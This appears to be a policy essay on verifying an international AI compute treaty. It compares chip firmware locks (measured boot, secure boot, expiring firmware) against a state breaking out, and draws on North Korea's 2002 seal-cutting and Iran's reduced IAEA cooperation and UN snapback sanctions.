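| Measured boot | Host installs firmware without the limit; reports stop or show a new hash | Run has reached 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Run has reached 1.6 × 10²⁶, passing the target on day 72 |
| Secure boot | Run stays halted; other work continues; host starts attacking the lock | No change, unless the host has found a bypass | No change, unless the host has found a bypass |
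| Secure boot with expiring firmware | Same as secure boot | Same as secure boot | Every chip stops, including those doing lawful work, unless the host has found a bypass |

Measured boot gives the other states a clear signal but leaves the host with full use of its chips. Expelling inspectors is a signal under any design, but the measurements add to it if the host leaves the chips connected. A host that had quarrelled with the inspectors about something else could keep sending matching reports to show that it hadn't resumed the run. If its reports stopped or showed a new hash, the other states would have more reason to suspect that it had.

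Secure boot gives the other parties to the treaty time, though nobody can say how much. If the host found a firmware flaw on day 30 that let it unlock every chip within hours, it would reach its target on about day 102. If it had to open the chips one by one, at an hour each on ten benches, it would get there on about day 144. A hundred benches would bring that forward to day 107. Meanwhile, the host could use all its chips for anything the approved firmware allowed, so it would lose little by leaving the treaty.

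Expiring firmware gives the other states leverage, because the host would lose the use of all its chips on day 90. Those states can offer to renew the firmware if the inspectors return.

If the approved firmware only counted operations, the host could unplug the network cable and keep training without changing the firmware. It would pass its target on day 72, 18 days before the firmware expired. A one-month firmware lifetime would stop the training at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime that short for the earliest firmware versions, though their reason is to get bugs fixed quickly.

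Offline licences can be shorter still, because nobody has to write or review new code for each one. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware for existing chips that would need occasional authorisation, which auditors could make conditional on evidence of how the host had been using the chips. A host that expelled the auditors would fail that condition, so it would be refused a new licence under a rule it had already accepted. With weekly licences, it would have at most a week of computing left, provided it couldn't save licences up. However, a failed delivery could also shut down an honest host within a week.

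### A lock that the host can attack undisturbed

Before the breakout, a host attacking its own chips had to hide the work from inspectors and account for any chips it damaged. Afterwards, it can assign its best engineers and give them as many chips as they need. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a bypass in any month. The lock would have a 73% chance of lasting three months, a 28% chance of lasting a year and an 8% chance of lasting two years. The 10% figure is invented, but the lock eventually fails with any constant monthly chance of success.

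Approved firmware also becomes easier to attack as it ages. The other states will keep finding flaws and patching them on their own chips, and a host that obtains a patch can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. The host may then be able to exploit that flaw on its own chips, which still run the old version.

Firmware that expires after 90 days doesn't remove this problem, because the chip is still intact and a host that finds a bypass on day 200 can start it again. The host could also attack the clock that tracks the firmware's lifetime. If it made the clock run at half speed, the firmware would last 180 days.

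Signature checks alone therefore only delay an open adversary, and lasting prevention needs a tamper-responsive enclosure. Suppose one attempt to unlock a chip in five succeeds and the enclosure ruins the chip after every failure. The host would have 4,000 working chips instead of 20,000, and the rest of its run would take about a year instead of 72 days. If failed attempts did no damage, the host could keep trying until it had unlocked all 20,000.

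Even a good enclosure wouldn't stop a host that had stolen the signing keys or found a flaw in the approved firmware.

### Who can extend expiring firmware

Suppose a treaty uses Aarne and Petrie's extension rule with three powers, the host and two others. All three must sign new firmware, but any two can extend the current version. Version 7 expires on day 90, and by day 80 talks about version 8 have failed. Any two can then sign an order that moves the expiry date to day 180. Each chip checks the two signatures and updates its stored date.

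After a breakout, whether the other states have any leverage depends on how many signatures an extension needs. If one is enough, the host can extend its own firmware indefinitely. If two are needed, the host can't do this alone, but the other two powers' chips also run version 7 and will also stop on day 90. Those powers can't replace it with version 8 without the host's signature. If they extend version 7, the extension will work on every chip that runs it, and the host will need only a copy of the file to keep its own chips running.

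The other powers could avoid this by signing extensions that list the chips they cover. Such an extension is a discretionary licence that would let two powers stop the host's chips while their own kept running. But a state might not join if it feared that others would use the licence to coerce it in other disputes. In a treaty between only two states, an extension that needed both signatures would let either side stop all the chips, including its own.

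Aarne and Petrie mention an alternative to expiry in which chip owners attest to the version they are running and other states threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind. That might keep a cooperative host up to date, but it would place no technical limit on a host that had already decided to accept the retaliation.

### North Korea's seals, December 2002

North Korea gave nine days' warning before it broke the IAEA's seals. Under an agreement with the United States, it had kept its plutonium reactor and related plants at Yongbyon frozen since 1994, and inspectors had lived at the site to confirm this. On 12 December 2002 it told the agency that it was lifting the freeze, and that it would act alone if the agency did not remove its seals and cameras.

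On 21 December 2002 the inspectors reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). The next day North Korea cut the seals on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December it had removed seals and disabled cameras at the plant that could extract plutonium from the rods. It then ordered the inspectors out, and the last two left on 31 December.

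The other states knew what had happened almost at once but took much longer to respond. The IAEA's board passed a critical resolution on 6 January 2003 and reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 12 February. On 9 April the council expressed "concern", according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea reported its first nuclear test and almost three years and ten months after North Korea cut the first seals.

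There wasn't enough time for such a delay. Experts said at the time that North Korea could extract plutonium from the rods within weeks, and Joe Biden, then a senator, thought it could build four or five more weapons within a year (Los Angeles Times, 2002). By July 2003, North Korean officials had told the United States that they had finished processing all the rods.

That information came from North Korea itself. US officials confirmed on 27 February that the reactor was running again, but with the inspectors gone, outsiders had no cameras or seals to check the claims about plutonium. Similarly, if a chip treaty's verifier received a prompt signal that the host state had stopped complying, it would still have to guess what the state was doing with the chips a month later.

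A formal notice period did not help either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in January 2003 North Korea gave one day. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022*, North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the decision a day before it took effect, so it claimed to have served nearly all the notice already. Firmware with a three-month lifetime would expire on schedule whatever the state argued, provided the lock held.

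The case also shows that a penalty can be followed by a worse violation. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, which North Korea later denied. The international consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil suspended deliveries in November, and North Korea cited the suspension when it ended the freeze. It may have intended to end the freeze anyway, but other states deciding how to punish a hidden violation would have to consider whether the host might respond by violating the treaty openly.

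Inspectors returned in July 2007 after new negotiations and sealed the plants again, but they left in April 2009 and have not returned. The IAEA now relies on what it can see from outside the country. It recently identified a new enrichment plant by comparing satellite images with photographs in North Korea's state media (ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026)). In April 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that North Korea had a few dozen warheads, according to Euronews (2026).

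### Iran's cameras and its missing uranium

Iran reduced its cooperation in stages. In February 2021 it stopped sharing recordings from cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it over unexplained traces of uranium, it began removing 27 of the cameras. About 40 others stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, announced the removal almost immediately and warned that after three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct what it had missed. Iran faced no penalty specifically for removing the cameras.

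A host could withdraw from a chip treaty in stages, for example by disconnecting its military data centres while its commercial ones kept reporting. The other states would know at once, but each step might seem too small to justify a strong response.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. Iran made its larger break with the agency in late June, when it suspended cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, and that it blames the attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors. Iran is an imperfect model for a host that breaks out unprovoked, since it closed the sites after other states had bombed them.

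By November 2025 inspectors were back at several undamaged sites (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but a second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new sanctions.

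The IAEA still doesn't know what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 attacks it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In a report of 13 November 2026 it said that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, and that it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said the same month that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»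 في غياب المفتشين*.

A host state can move AI chips by lorry, as it can uranium but not enrichment plants. Once the reports stop, a verifier that knew exactly where 20,000 chips were may not know where any of them are three months later.

### Sanctions that return without a new vote

UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 through a mechanism called snapback, which was designed to get around vetoes. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement lifted earlier sanctions but let any participant in the agreement report a serious breach. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but couldn't use its veto to keep them lifted.

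Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, and a Chinese and Russian attempt to delay the deadline failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows a limit of the mechanism, since sanctions depend on other states to apply them.

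The 30 days also understate how long the response took. Iran had exceeded the agreement's uranium limit in July 2019, more than six years before the 30 days began. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the council rejected the attempt because Washington had already left the agreement. The European governments waited until their right to use it was about to lapse in October 2025.

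| Open step | When others knew | First formal response | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea cuts seals, December 2002 | Same day | Board resolution after 16 days | After 3 years and 10 months |
| Iran removes cameras, June 2022 | Almost immediately | No penalty specific to the removal | After 3 years and 3 months, as part of a wider dispute |
| Iran suspends cooperation, June 2025 | Immediately | European governments trigger snapback after 2 months | After 3 months |

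In all three cases, states learned of the step quickly but lost time deciding what to do. This supports Iklé's argument that detection deters only if a response follows.

Expiring firmware works like snapback, in that the penalty takes effect unless states agree to prevent it, rather than needing their agreement to begin. Unlike with snapback, nobody has to trigger expiry, and no other government has to carry it out. But expiry affects every party that runs the same firmware version, whereas snapback affected only Iran.

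The pressure may be greatest before the deadline. The Europeans had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. During the 30 days, Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps for resuming inspections. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the sanctions had returned and the IAEA's board had passed another resolution against Iran. If expiring chips followed this pattern, the other states would get the best terms before day 90. Afterwards the host would have less reason to bargain, because it would already have suffered the loss.

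### What the other states can still do

The quickest response is for other states to withdraw too, because those whose chips aren't locked can start large training runs the day they decide to. Although this doesn't require stopping the host, they need to decide early, since a state with a cluster equal to the host's would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations behind after a 30-day debate. If enforced rules had locked its chips as well, it would fall further behind while it unlocked them.

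Cutting off the supply of chips is much slower, because the host keeps every chip it already owns. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a cut would still hurt the host in the long run and could prevent it from expanding. But an Epoch AI estimate cited by Petrie and Aarne suggests that chips remain useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears, so a cut would hardly affect a run that needed only 72 days.

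Sanctions also take time. A 30-day snapback would finish before day 72 only if someone triggered it by day 42, and the economic harm would come later still. Sanctions might therefore do more to deter a breakout than to stop one in progress. An AI treaty could strengthen the threat of sanctions by combining it with supply cuts. The parties could lift export restrictions on chips for a few months at a time, so that they would return unless both sides renewed the exemption.

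Sabotage and military force can take effect within hours, but only after long preparation. Saboteurs may need access to a data centre's power, cooling or software before the crisis begins, and planners need to know where the chips are. At first, planners could use the treaty's list of declared sites. A host would know this when it signed, and could be reluctant to declare its most important sites. If it meant to break out of the treaty, it could move the chips beforehand or soon after.

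The attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three enrichment plants, but the IAEA has since lost track of the uranium. Bombing a data centre could likewise destroy some chips and leave the rest unaccounted for. It could also start a war between nuclear-armed states, a far greater danger than most violations of a training limit.

The delay from secure boot is therefore most useful to states that are considering slow responses. With measured boot alone, the host in the example reaches its target in 72 days, so the others can rely only on matching withdrawal or on force they have already prepared. A lock that held for a year would allow time for sanctions and negotiations, and perhaps remove the pressure to attack. But the other states wouldn't know how long the lock would hold, and might not notice when it failed. If they planned on a year and the host found a bypass in the second month,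 they could still be negotiating when the host finished the run.

### If the host comes back

A breakout is not always permanent, as North Korea's readmission of inspectors in 2007 showed. Aarne and Petrie expect trust to be hard to rebuild, because a state that has broken one agreement may have committed other violations that nobody has found. They suggest that the state could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to compensate for the lost trust.

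If the chips' records survived, inspectors could use the fuses and cycle counters that recorded unapproved firmware to work out which chips the host had altered and for how long. They could learn much less from cut seals about what happened after the cutting. But the host would have had the chips to itself for the whole period, so inspectors could rely on these records only where the enclosures showed no sign of tampering. They would also have to account for every chip, because the host could return the untouched ones and report the rest as broken or lost.
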